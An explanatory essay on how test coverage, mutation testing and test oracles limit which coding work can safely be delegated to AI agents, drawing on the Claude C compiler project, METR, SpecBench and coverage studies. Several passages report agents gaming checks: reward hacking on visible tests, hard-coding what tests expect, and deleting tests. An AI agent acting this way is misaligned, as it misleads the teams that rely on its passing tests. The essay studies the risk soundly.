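# Test coverage as a limit on delegating software work to AI agents

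## What tests check, and what changes when an agent writes the code

A software test is code that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Programmers have written tests for decades, mostly to check whether a change has broken something that worked before. Tests matter more now that AI agents write so much of the code. An agent is an AI model that reads and edits code, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges the task done. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so teams often accept a change because the tests pass. One might conclude that a project's existing tests, more than the agent's skill, determine which work its owners can safely delegate. Whether that is right depends first on what a test can detect, most of which can be shown with one small function.

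### One function and one test

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain the basics of testing with a function that picks out leap years. Multiples of 4 qualify, but the last year of a century counts only if it is a multiple of 400. That makes 2000 and 2024 leap years and 1900 an ordinary one. A version in the programming language Python, with a check added for years before 1, takes ten lines:

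```
 1  def is_leap_year(year):
 2      if year < 1:
 3          raise ValueError("no such year")
 4      if year % 400 == 0:
 5          return True
 6      if year % 100 == 0:
 7          return False
 8      if year % 4 == 0:
 9          return True
10      return False
```

The sign `%` gives the remainder of a division, so the condition on line 4 holds when 400 goes into the year exactly. `return` hands back an answer and ends the function, while `raise` stops it with an error. For 1900 the conditions on lines 2 and 4 do not hold, the one on line 6 does, and the function returns False at line 7. A test for this case is two lines long:

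```
def test_1900_is_not_a_leap_year():
    assert is_leap_year(1900) == False
```

The input is 1900 and the expected result is False. The second line is an assertion, a condition that must hold for the test to pass. If it does not hold, the test fails, and the testing tool prints the name of the test and the line that failed.

Suppose a programmer deletes lines 6 and 7, thinking them redundant. The year 1900 now reaches line 8, where the function returns True because 1900 is divisible by 4, and the test fails. If the programmer deletes lines 4 and 5 instead, the function gives the wrong answer for 2000, but the test still passes because it only tries 1900. A pass means that the program gave the expected answer for the inputs somebody thought to try.

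### The test suite and continuous integration

A project keeps its automated checks together in a test suite, which may hold a few dozen tests or many thousands. Some tests call a single function, while others start the whole program and use it as a customer would.

Most teams run the suite on every proposed change, a practice called continuous integration. On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, a proposed change usually arrives as a pull request, a set of edits that the project's owners can inspect and then merge into the main code or refuse. A server runs the suite on the edits, and many projects block the merge until every test passes. The main aim is to catch regressions, meaning behaviour that used to work and stops working after a change. Deleting lines 6 and 7 causes one. The suite runs every time because the programmer may have been working on something else and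 had no reason to try the year 1900 by hand.

### Where the expected answer comes from

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right. It can be an assertion, a reference program, a specification or a person. If a program has to say whether 1900 was a leap year, the rules of the calendar give the right answer. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Researchers call this the oracle problem.

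Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that language models write or apply, and sorted them by what a tester would point to in defending a verdict. They list seven possibilities:

- a written description of what the program should do
- the existing code and its tests
- an earlier version of the program
- a separate program meant to do the same job
- criteria that a person supplies for the occasion
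- plain signs of trouble, such as a crash
- the language model's own general knowledge

In just over half of the studies, the oracle did not use a written specification. Mughal and Bilal argue that an oracle is no more trustworthy than its source, but their argument is conceptual and they did not measure error rates.

An oracle drawn from the existing code can detect later changes but not a bug that is already there. For example, if `is_leap_year` had never contained lines 6 and 7, someone might have created a test by running the function on 1900 and recording its answer, True. That test would pass until somebody corrected the function, and then it would fail.

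Competent people can also disagree about the right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines an oracle as the expected result of one test on one version of the program, and warns that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. For example, lines 2 and 3 of the function make it stop with an error for the year 0, where it would otherwise return True. Historians have no year 0, because they go straight from 1 BC to AD 1, but astronomers do count one, and it is a leap year. If an old test expects True, its failure might reveal a mistake in the new code, or the test might be out of date. Running the suite again will not settle which, so somebody has to decide what the program is for.

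### Line coverage and diff coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run during testing. Suppose the suite for the ten-line function has two tests, one for 1900 and one for 2024. Line 1 runs when Python loads the file, and the two tests together run lines 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Lines 3, 5 and 10 never run, so line coverage is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

Diff coverage is the same measure applied to one change, the share of added or changed lines that run when the tests run. If the change under review added lines 2 and 3, diff coverage is 50%, because both tests run line 2 and neither runs line 3. Adding a test for the year 0 would bring it to 100%.

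Both figures count lines that ran, but neither measures whether a test checked the outcome. Mutation testing tries to fill this gap by planting small faults on purpose to see whether any test fails.

### The agent's loop

Suppose the function lacks the century rule, and a user complains that a booking form accepts 29 February 1900. Starting from the written complaint, the agent searches the project for code that handles dates, and reads the function and the tests that call it. It adds the missing rule but puts it above the rule for 400, so the function now treats 2000 as an ordinary year. When the agent runs the suite, a test for the year 2000 fails, with a message showing that the test expected True and got False. That message is added to the text the model uses to work out its next step. The agent swaps the two rules and runs the suite again. Everything passes, so it writes a short summary,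 opens a pull request and stops.

This agent learned about the year 2000 only from an old test, and it needed no more than average skill to use that information. Without the test, it would have stopped one round earlier, with a wrong function and an equally clean report.

Here the agent used the suite's failures to guide its edits, and continuous integration then ran the same suite to check whether the change was acceptable. Human programmers used tests in both ways too, but a person who understood the purpose of the code had written the change, and usually a colleague had read it. When an agent writes the change and nobody reads it closely, a mistake that no test detects passes through both stages, because both rely on the same tests.

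*TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of a small operating system written entirely by AI, illustrates how heavily an agent can rely on its tests. One test starts the system on a simulated computer, types commands and compares the printed output with what should appear. The agent ran this test 51 times, and after more than a third of those runs it had more work to do. The test failed 15 times and gave no verdict another 4 times, typically because something hung, crashed or would not build.

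The same project's tests also had faults. The program that ran one group of tests silently skipped one because it had no expected result on file. Another test passed when it should have failed. The project's compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, mishandled one form of multiplication, so array positions came out wrong. The test stored values in the wrong positions and read them back from the same ones, so it found what it expected. According to the account, no test result is more dangerous than a wrong pass, since the agent takes it at face value. The weakness was discovered only during the search for the multiplication fault, and even then nobody strengthened the test. The counts from this one project would not carry over to another, but any project can miss faults this way, because investigation starts when a test fails and stops when it passes.

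### Why people no longer read every line

Someone reading leap-year code can notice that the rule for 2000 is missing even when no test tries that year. Careful reading therefore served as a second check on correctness and made up for a lot of thin testing, but it is now scarce.

Part of the reason is volume. More than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents also take on longer jobs. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the March figures at 23% and 13%. On tasks they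 complete, agents typically work several times faster than humans, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes its researchers running several agents at once. A developer who does this has several sets of changes to read, each produced faster than the developer could have written it.

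In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, which allowed the study to separate the effect of the tools from other trends. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry over to the firms' software output because code review held it back. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. People at these firms were still reviewing code, but they had become the slow step, which puts a team under pressure to read less of the code and rely more on the test suite.

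Automatic checks pass some work that a person reviewing the whole of it would reject. METR builds its test tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can evaluate, and acknowledges that this makes them cleaner than most paid work. In follow-up research, it found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically instead of algorithmically.

### Four kinds of work

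How much of the desired behaviour a suite could already describe varies a great deal with the job.

A **migration** moves a program to a new language, framework (ready-made code on which a program is built) or version while keeping its behaviour the same. The program already does everything it should do afterwards, so existing tests could in principle describe nearly all of it, and developers can run the old program to check behaviour that no test covers. Differential testing gives the old and new programs the same inputs and examines every difference in output. In practice, tests that call Python functions directly will not run against a program rewritten in Java, so someone must translate them, whereas tests that operate the program from outside can be reused. Languages also differ in small ways that nobody thought to test when the program existed in only one language. For example, the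 remainder when −7 is divided by 3 is 2 in Python and −1 in Java.

A **refactor** improves the structure of code while keeping its behaviour the same. Lines 4 to 10 of the leap-year function could become a single line that combines the three conditions, and every test should give the same result before and after. Existing tests can again check almost all the required behaviour, but they can check very little of what the refactor is for, because making code easier to understand doesn't change the answers it returns. Some tests also depend on the internal structure, for instance by calling a function that the refactor removes. The agent then has to edit those tests along with the code, so their oracle is no longer independent of the change.

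If a test suite passed while a bug was present, none of its tests checks for the corrected behaviour, because such a test would have failed. The existing tests can show whether a bug fix breaks other behaviour they cover, but not whether it corrects the bug. A test may even have the buggy result as its expected value, in which case the right fix will make it fail. The usual remedy is to write a new test that fails before the fix and passes after it. If the agent writes that test, the expected result depends on how the agent interpreted the bug report.

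A **new feature** is behaviour the program has never had. Suppose the owners of the calendar code want it to handle the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, including 1900. The existing tests can confirm that the ordinary calendar still works. They don't cover the Julian calendar unless somebody wrote tests for it in advance, so an agent that misunderstood the request could pass them all. Features also sometimes change old behaviour on purpose, as the check for years before 1 did, and then some of the old tests should fail.

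Real tasks often mix these kinds. A request to upgrade to a new framework version may also include fixing two old bugs. If the test suite passes, that is good evidence that the upgrade worked but almost no evidence that the bugs are fixed.

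## The claim that tests set the limit, and the rival explanations

The claim is that a team can accept a capable agent's work without close reading if, and only if, the team's tests would reject the agent's errors. "Capable" means that the agent gets most attempts right, so the tests only have to catch occasional mistakes. The claim is about which work is safe to accept, not which work an agent can finish. If an agent fails at a job and the tests reject the attempt, the team loses some time but merges nothing wrong. The tests need to catch only the errors this agent would make on this job, not every possible fault.

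Suppose the leap-year function has tests for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A team could let an agent rewrite lines 4 to 10 and merge the result without reading it. The agent could reword the error message on line 3 just as easily, but no test checks the wording, so somebody should read that change.

A similar idea is well known in AI training. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task counts as verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who likewise calls verifiability the feature that best predicts whether AI can learn a task, because a model can practise only if it can start again, make many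 attempts and get a score for each. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* repeats Karpathy's claim that older software automates what people can specify, while the new kind automates what they can verify.

Wei and Karpathy explain why models become good at some tasks, which is a separate question from what a project's own tests do. An agent trained on well-tested problems elsewhere will still be skilled when it works on a project with no tests, but no automatic check will catch the errors it makes there.

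### The C compiler

The best-known case for the claim is *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from February 2026. In it, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for C, the language of the Linux kernel and much other system software. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 in an endless loop, without internet access. No agent directed the others. Each one claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and began a new session.

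After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the notoriously demanding one from GCC, the standard free C compiler. Carlini reports that it could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as several large databases and the game Doom.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He collected existing compiler suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. The checks had to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem." Late in the project the agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, so he set up continuous integration with stricter rules against merging such changes.

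When a suite has hundreds of separate tests, each agent can work on a different failure, but building the kernel is a single test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a check that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler, so each agent could look for faults in different files. Progress resumed with the same model and the same task, so in this instance the original test had been the obstacle.

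### What the compiler's tests missed

Carlini lists the compiler's failings himself. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into machine code and join the pieces, were unfinished and buggy, and his demonstration used GCC's instead. Even with every optimization on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC does with none. It could not build every project he tried, and its source code was much worse than what an expert would write.

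Outsiders soon found more faults. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent benchmark, the new compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of a Linux kernel without an error, but linking them produced about 40,784 errors, which fell into two patterns. The database SQLite, built with the same compiler, gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to run a set of operations that took 10.3 seconds when it was built with unoptimized GCC. Turning on the new compiler's optimization settings did not change its output. The first example in the compiler's own instructions, a program that prints a greeting, failed on fresh installations of two common Linux systems because the compiler could not find two standard header files, which describe ready-made parts of the language.

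Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the source code in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" and real progress for AI, but thinks several design choices suit passing tests better than handling C in general. *The Claude C compiler* (2026), a post that excerpts his review, includes his examples: the optimizer re-reads assembly text instead of working on a structured internal form, the parser recovers poorly from errors, and the compiler apparently hard-codes what its tests need from the system's header files instead of parsing them. Lattner considers the treatment of header files the main sign that the compiler will not generalize well beyond its test suite.

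The most informative follow-up came from John Regehr, whose research group builds tools that test compilers on randomly generated programs. Someone had already tried two of these tools on the new compiler, which silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr (2026) ran one tool in a loop, shrank each failing program to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix. The only other guidance Codex had was good compilers to compare against. After 11 fixes, Regehr ran about 200,000 random programs from each tool and found no further mistranslations.

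Regehr points out that the repairs could have failed, because the compiler could have been too specialized to its original tests to be fixed. He did not judge whether the fixes were good code, and his tools generate programs that use only part of the C language. Still, this comes close to an experiment on the claim, since an ordinary agent with a stronger oracle removed errors that the original suite had missed.

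Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, concludes from such cases that if an agent is free to do some part of a job badly, nobody can rely on it to do that part well. He now counts 34 mistranslation bugs that survived the original tests, and argues that they would not have existed if the agents had had the random tests from the start. He guesses that the compiled programs were slow for a similar reason, and that a simple count of executed instructions would have helped.

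In Regehr's second example, the agent stayed the same and the checks improved. He asked Codex to write routines that a compiler uses to deduce facts about a value, such as which of its binary digits must be zero. Codex's work without tools was fair. Once it could run tools that checked whether each routine's deductions were correct and how precise they were, it produced better results than he had seen in any real compiler or in his own group's research.

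However, a C compiler is an unusually favourable case. C has a written standard, large public test suites and mature compilers to compare against. The models had also learned from a great deal of compiler code, as critics in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* complained. Because both the agents and the tests were strong, it is hard to say how much each contributed. Carlini also had to keep adding to the test suites he found throughout the project.

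### Error rate and detection rate

Simple arithmetic can separate the two contributions. Let p be the agent's error rate, the share of its changes that are wrong, and let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong changes that the tests reject. The wrong changes that get through are then p(1 − d) of the total. If every correct change passes, the share of wrong changes among those that pass is:

```
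p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)
```

Here is how that works out for 200 changes. The fractions are averages, since nobody merges half a change.

| Case | Error rate | Detection rate | Wrong changes written | Wrong changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15% | 55% | 30 | 13.5 | 7.4% |
| Better tests | 15% | 90% | 30 | 3 | 1.7% |
| Better agent | 3% | 55% | 6 | 2.7 | 1.4% |

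Better tests and better agents can substitute for each other. Halving the agent's error rate halves the number of wrong changes that get through, and so does halving the share of errors that the tests miss. A team that can tolerate 3 wrong changes in 200 could use an agent that errs on 15% of changes if its tests catch 90% of the errors. If the tests catch only 55%, the team would need an agent that errs on only 3.3% of changes.

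So the arithmetic alone does not show that tests matter more than skill. That conclusion also requires that detection vary more than error rates do from one piece of work to the next, or that a team can change it more easily. There is some support for this. Any team can rent the same model as its competitors, while each team has its own test suite, which often covers one part of the program thoroughly and another hardly at all. But error rates also vary a lot. For instance, OpenAI's agents did markedly worse on longer research tasks.

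### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula counts every error equally, so a misspelled label weighs as much as a wrong payment. Suppose a correct change adds one unit of value and a wrong one does c units of harm. At the starting point, 170 correct changes and 13.5 wrong ones pass the tests, so accepting everything that passes is worthwhile on average only if c is below about 12.6. With the better tests, the break-even value of c is about 57. A team might accept every passing change to an internal report page at the starting point, but refuse to do so for payroll even with the better tests.

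The formula also leaves out agents' retries after a change is rejected. If each attempt is independent and the agent continues until one passes, all 200 tasks end in an accepted change. The share of wrong ones is still 7.4%, so about 14.7 wrong changes are accepted instead of 13.5. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that no number of retries can lower that share. They let models retry short programming exercises until a small set of tests passed, then ran a much larger set on the results. Weaker models' passing solutions failed the larger set more often, and some models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited retries.

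The problem is worst for difficult tasks, because they take more attempts and more wrong solutions pass the tests. If an agent gets a certain kind of task wrong 60% of the time and the tests catch 55% of its errors, 40% of the changes that pass are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues applied a penalty for each wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The models they tested are two years old and much weaker than current ones, which affects the figures but not the reasoning.

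The detection rate falls when the agent can run the same tests that are later used to evaluate its work. An agent that runs the suite before submitting will fix whatever fails, so the errors left in the finished change are the ones the suite does not detect. The 55% in the table therefore has to describe the agent's first drafts, and it applies to finished work only if the agent properly corrects every error the tests reveal. If the agent changes the code just enough to pass on the tested inputs, the error remains and the tests no longer detect it.

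*SpecBench* (2026) uses 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to a whole operating-system kernel, to estimate how much this matters. The agents got a written specification and visible tests of each feature separately, and were also scored on hidden tests that used the features in combination. All the leading agents scored near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, which means satisfying the check without doing the job. Some of it could equally come from agents trying and failing to make the features work together, but in either case the visible tests overstated the quality of the work.

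Finally, tests sometimes reject correct changes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks taken from real projects, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required details that the request never mentioned, while others checked too little and passed incomplete solutions.

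In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe similar trouble with the hidden checks they wrote for a benchmark on reviving and rebuilding software. They found 28 defects, of which 24 made the checks reject correct work and 2 made them accept wrong work. In all but one case they had first blamed the model. One of the 2 was in a fluid simulation task, where a 134-line program could pass every check without simulating anything. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported a hard-coded zero for a quantity that the check should have calculated itself.

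If the tests at the starting point also rejected 10% of correct changes, they would reject 17 correct changes along with 16.5 wrong ones, so about half of all failures would be false alarms. Someone would have to investigate those, or the agent would change code that was already correct.

### Rival explanations

If the agent's own error rate sets the limit, a better model should make more work acceptable even when the tests stay the same, and there is good evidence that it does. Carlini tried the compiler project on successive Claude models. The early Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could. Passing a large suite was therefore weaker evidence that a compiler would work on real projects when the weaker model had written it. Liu and colleagues gave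 eight models the same 13 rebuilding tasks with the same hidden checks, and the models passed between 2 and 13 of them.

A model can also lack the skill for a task even when the result is easy to check. Part of the startup code for Linux on ordinary PCs must fit into 32 kilobytes, and the new compiler's version came to over 60. Opus 4.6 could not shrink it enough, so the compiler used GCC for that part. Better tests would not have helped, because the code was already plainly too big. This doesn't contradict the claim about what is safe to accept, since nobody mistook the oversized code for a success. But on the hardest jobs, a team may reach the limits of the model before the limits of its tests.

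Unclear specifications would leave a different pattern: several capable agents would make reasonable choices, whether the same or different, and all would be wrong by a standard that nobody had written down. Replacing the model would not fix this, and adding tests would not help until someone decided what they should expect. In the work by Liu and colleagues, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that disagreed with the reference answer, which had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. OpenAI also found tasks whose hidden tests checked requirements that nobody could reasonably have inferred. This explanation overlaps with the claim that tests set the limit, because tests can serve as part of a specification. For example, the models might have inferred the scale factor from one worked currency example. The two explanations are distinct only where the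 project's owners have not yet decided what the software should do.

A third possibility is that human reviewers are the bottleneck. If so, accepted output should rise when a team adds reviewers or keeps its changes small, and barely rise when the agent gets faster. The queue of unread changes would grow, but faults in merged changes would not particularly increase. Chen and Stratton's finding that code review held back the gains from coding agents fits this explanation. But reviewers delay only the changes that need reading, and strong tests reduce how many do, so this explanation is compatible with the claim that tests set the limit.

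Poor design coherence is a harder rival explanation to assess because its effects are delayed. Every change can pass its tests and look fine to a reviewer while the program becomes harder to work on. Each new feature should then take more work and break more as the program grows, even with the same agent and equally thorough tests. Carlini's project showed signs of this. He tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, but new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked. Continuous integration can keep such breakages out of the main code, but it does not make the next feature easier to add.

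Regehr describes another case, in which an agent built a program for reading web pages, relying on a large existing test suite. The agent produced a poor architecture, and the human author had to guide it through several refactors before development could continue. Regehr is enthusiastic about automatic checks, but he knows of no good one for architecture, maintainability or needless complexity, and he thinks they would miss some security flaws. Lattner expects design and deciding what to build to become the scarce skills as writing code gets easier.

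METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) helps weigh some of these explanations against each other. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests, most of which had passed the automated tests for their tasks. The maintainers did not know which pull requests came from agents. As a baseline, they also reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this baseline, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' test-passing changes.

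Some of the rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests could in principle have caught those. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour would not have caught. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments, so current agents might well do better. The main gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that work that would have failed the tests now passed them but was poorly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then mostly improved how the code was written, which suggests that code quality also depends partly on the agent's skill.

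## Measuring what the existing tests would catch

A team cannot measure its detection rate directly, because nobody knows in advance which wrong changes its agents will make. It can measure coverage and the mutation score, which both give some indication of that rate. The mutation score is the share of deliberately planted faults that make a test fail. Coverage is far easier to collect, and it is enough to expose the worst gaps, because a test cannot fail over a mistake in a line it never runs.

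### Coverage of agents' real changes

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agent-written code the tests in ordinary projects run. It examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents from a public dataset, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, not just its tests, 49.6% also added or edited tests, and the rest relied only on the project's existing tests.

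To measure coverage, the researchers had to build each project and run its whole test suite on each change. They used only merged pull requests from projects that had at least ten by agents, and excluded some projects that would not build. That left 213 Java changes from 10 projects and 1,664 Python changes from 34. When an agent had edited tests, they ran the suite with and without those edits to separate the existing tests' coverage from what the agent's tests added.

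Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. They tended to run either all of a change or none of it. They ran every changed line in 34.3% of the Java changes and no changed lines in 64.8% of the Python changes. The projects merged all 1,079 of those Python changes. A passing suite could show that other parts of the program still worked, but it gave no evidence about the changed lines.

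Dipongkor and colleagues also break coverage down by kind of work, but only for the changes that included test edits, 64 in Java and 605 in Python. The main categories were:

| Kind of change | Language | Number of changes | Lines run by existing tests | Lines run once the agent's tests are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | Java | 17 | 39.7% | 87.0% |
| New feature | Python | 364 | 18.3% | 31.3% |
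| Bug fix | Java | 29 | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| Bug fix | Python | 141 | 36.4% | 42.9% |
| Refactor | Python | 44 | 42.9% | 46.6% |

New features had the lowest coverage, as expected. The figure for refactors is more worrying. Existing tests should be most useful there, but in these Python projects they ran fewer than half of the lines agents rewrote.

A minority of changes account for the gain from the agents' own tests in the last column. Coverage rose in 23 of the 64 Java changes and 136 of the 605 Python ones. In 42.2% of the Java changes, it could not rise because the existing tests already ran every changed line. Among the other Java changes without a gain, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. The counts do not separate justified deletions, where the program no longer needs the behaviour a test checks, from unjustified ones, where the test was merely in the way. In Python, about three quarters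 of the changes without a gain included new tests, but those tests ran code other than the lines the agent had just written. Dipongkor and colleagues did not establish why.

Tests covered little of the error-handling code in either language, even with the agents' tests included. They missed 86.0% of the lines that agents added inside error-handling blocks in Java and 81.0% in Python, compared with 16.1% and 63.1% of simple assignments. The Java figure for error handling rests on only 43 lines, but the pattern is plausible because such lines run only when something goes wrong, such as a lost connection or a damaged file, and a test has to cause the failure deliberately. The leap-year tests for 1900 and 2024 likewise never reach line 3 of the function. If an agent broke the code that handles a failed payment, a test suite like these would probably still pass.

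These percentages come only from merged changes in projects that the researchers could build. The Java projects were smaller than is typical of the dataset, with a median of 29,000 lines compared with 102,000. OpenAI's Codex made most of the pull requests in the source dataset (1,018 of 1,278 in Java and 5,209 of 7,191 in Python). Another team's figures could be much better or worse, but a team can easily measure its own, since standard coverage tools list the lines that ran and version control lists the lines that changed.

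Diff coverage has limits too. Dipongkor and colleagues counted only lines that a change added, as is usual. If an agent deleted lines 6 and 7 of the leap-year function, there would be no added lines to measure, although the test for 1900 would fail. A change can also damage code outside the part it was meant to edit. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) audited EDIT-Bench, a set of small editing tasks based on programmers' real requests, and found that its tests typically ran 40% of the file being edited. Of the test suites with low coverage of the edit itself, 59% would not have detected unrequested changes elsewhere. It therefore helps to measure coverage of the surrounding file too, which a team can do before handing over the task.

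### Running a line without checking it

Suppose a shop charges a delivery fee of 5 on orders below 100 and nothing on orders of 100 or more. The function and its two tests might look like this:

```
def delivery_fee(amount):
    if amount >= 100:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_large_order():
    assert delivery_fee(150) == 0

def test_small_order():
    assert delivery_fee(20) == 5
```

The tests run every line and try both outcomes of the condition, so line coverage is 100%. Suppose an agent tidies up this code and changes `amount >= 100` to `amount > 100`. A customer whose order comes to exactly 100 will now pay 5. Both tests still pass, and diff coverage is also 100% because both tests run the changed line.

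Coverage would stay at 100% even if somebody removed the expected results and left only the two calls to `delivery_fee`. The tests would then fail only if the function crashed.

Mutation testing exposes this weakness. The table gives the outcome of each test on four mutants, which are copies of the function with one fault each. It includes a possible third test for an order of exactly 100.

| Fault in the mutant | Order of 150, expecting 0 | Order of 20, expecting 5 | Order of 100, expecting 0 |
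|---|---|---|---|
| `>= 100` becomes `> 100` | passes | passes | fails |
| `>= 100` becomes `< 100` | fails | fails | fails |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | fails | passes | fails |
| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | passes | fails | passes |

The original two tests detect three of the four mutants, so the mutation score is 75%. The third test detects the remaining mutant and raises the score to 100%, although it does not increase coverage.

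Even a score of 100% means only that the tests caught every mutant somebody made. If a fifth mutant waived the fee starting at 99 instead of 100, all three tests would still pass, because none of them uses an order of 99.

Real projects show the same gap between running code and checking it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the test suites of ten widely used agent programs, focusing on the code that handles a language model's output, such as code that reads the answer and starts the requested tool. On average, the tests ran 44% of those lines and detected 34% of the mutants. Kimi Code, a coding agent, had the best-tested code of the ten. Its tests ran 92.8% of the lines but detected only 70.9% of the mutants. Browser Use and PR-Agent, both written in Python, had similar line coverage, at 28.3% and 27.1%, but their mutation scores were 25.2% and 16.9%.

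### How mutation testing works

Mutation testing starts with a test suite that passes on the unmodified program. A tool then applies mutation operators, which are rules for making small faults. Google's system had five operators in 2021, according to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues). They replace one arithmetic sign with another, replace one comparison with another, exchange "and" and "or", insert a symbol such as a minus or a "not", or delete a block of statements. Each use of an operator produces one mutant.

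The tool runs the tests on each mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails and "survives" if every test passes. Somebody then has to look at the survivors. Survivors often point to a missing test, as the first mutant of the fee function did. Others are real faults that nobody would bother to test for, such as a missing line in a log file.

Some survivors are equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program, so no test could kill them. For whole numbers, changing `year < 1` to `year <= 0` in the leap-year function makes no difference. Whether a mutant is equivalent can depend on facts outside the code. Changing `amount >= 100` to `amount > 99` is harmless if the shop's prices are whole numbers, but otherwise it would wrongly waive the fee on an order of 99.50.

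Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) point out in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* that no program can identify every equivalent mutant, and sorting them by hand is slow and error-prone. For their study, they assumed that any mutant that survived a project's full suite was equivalent. This removed between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants, depending on the project, and they acknowledge that it overestimates the number of equivalent mutants. A team cannot use this shortcut to judge its own suite, because every suite would score 100%.

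Mutation scores also depend on which mutants are counted. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports one score as 26.09% when it includes mutants on lines that no test executes, and 41.38% when it excludes them. The paper warns against comparing its percentages with those of other studies. The lower figure is more relevant to decisions about delegation, since an agent can make mistakes on unexecuted lines too.

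Mutation testing treats the current program as correct. If the shop's policy were to waive the fee from 50, the function would be wrong, but the three tests would still pass and their score would still be 4 out of 4. Petrović and colleagues acknowledge that mutants help test whether a program carries out an algorithm correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm. This limit matters mainly for bug fixes and new features, where the score measures only how well the tests protect the behaviour that should stay the same.

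### Cost, and mutating only the changed lines

The simplest form of mutation testing runs the whole suite once for every mutant. The five Java programs that Inozemtseva and Holmes studied produced between 9,552 and 50,302 mutants each. With 10,000 mutants and a suite that takes ten minutes, a single machine would need 69 days. Running only the tests that reach the mutated line saves a lot of time, but a large project still needs a lot of computing time.

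In 2021, Google was running tests 500 million times a day to check 60,000 changes. Mutating all of its code was infeasible, so it mutated only the lines in each proposed change. The system skipped lines that no test ran, because the coverage report already showed those, and lines where a fault would hardly matter, such as logging. It made at most one mutant on each remaining line, choosing the operator based on which mutants had survived in similar code and which ones developers had found useful.

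The surviving mutants then appeared as comments in code review, with at most seven per file. A reviewer could click "Please fix" to ask the code's author to deal with one, and the author could mark one as not useful, which helped improve later choices of mutants. Google did not calculate a mutation score in this process, because developers would have found the number hard to act on. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that the system had made almost 17 million mutants for 760,000 changes and shown 2 million of them to developers.

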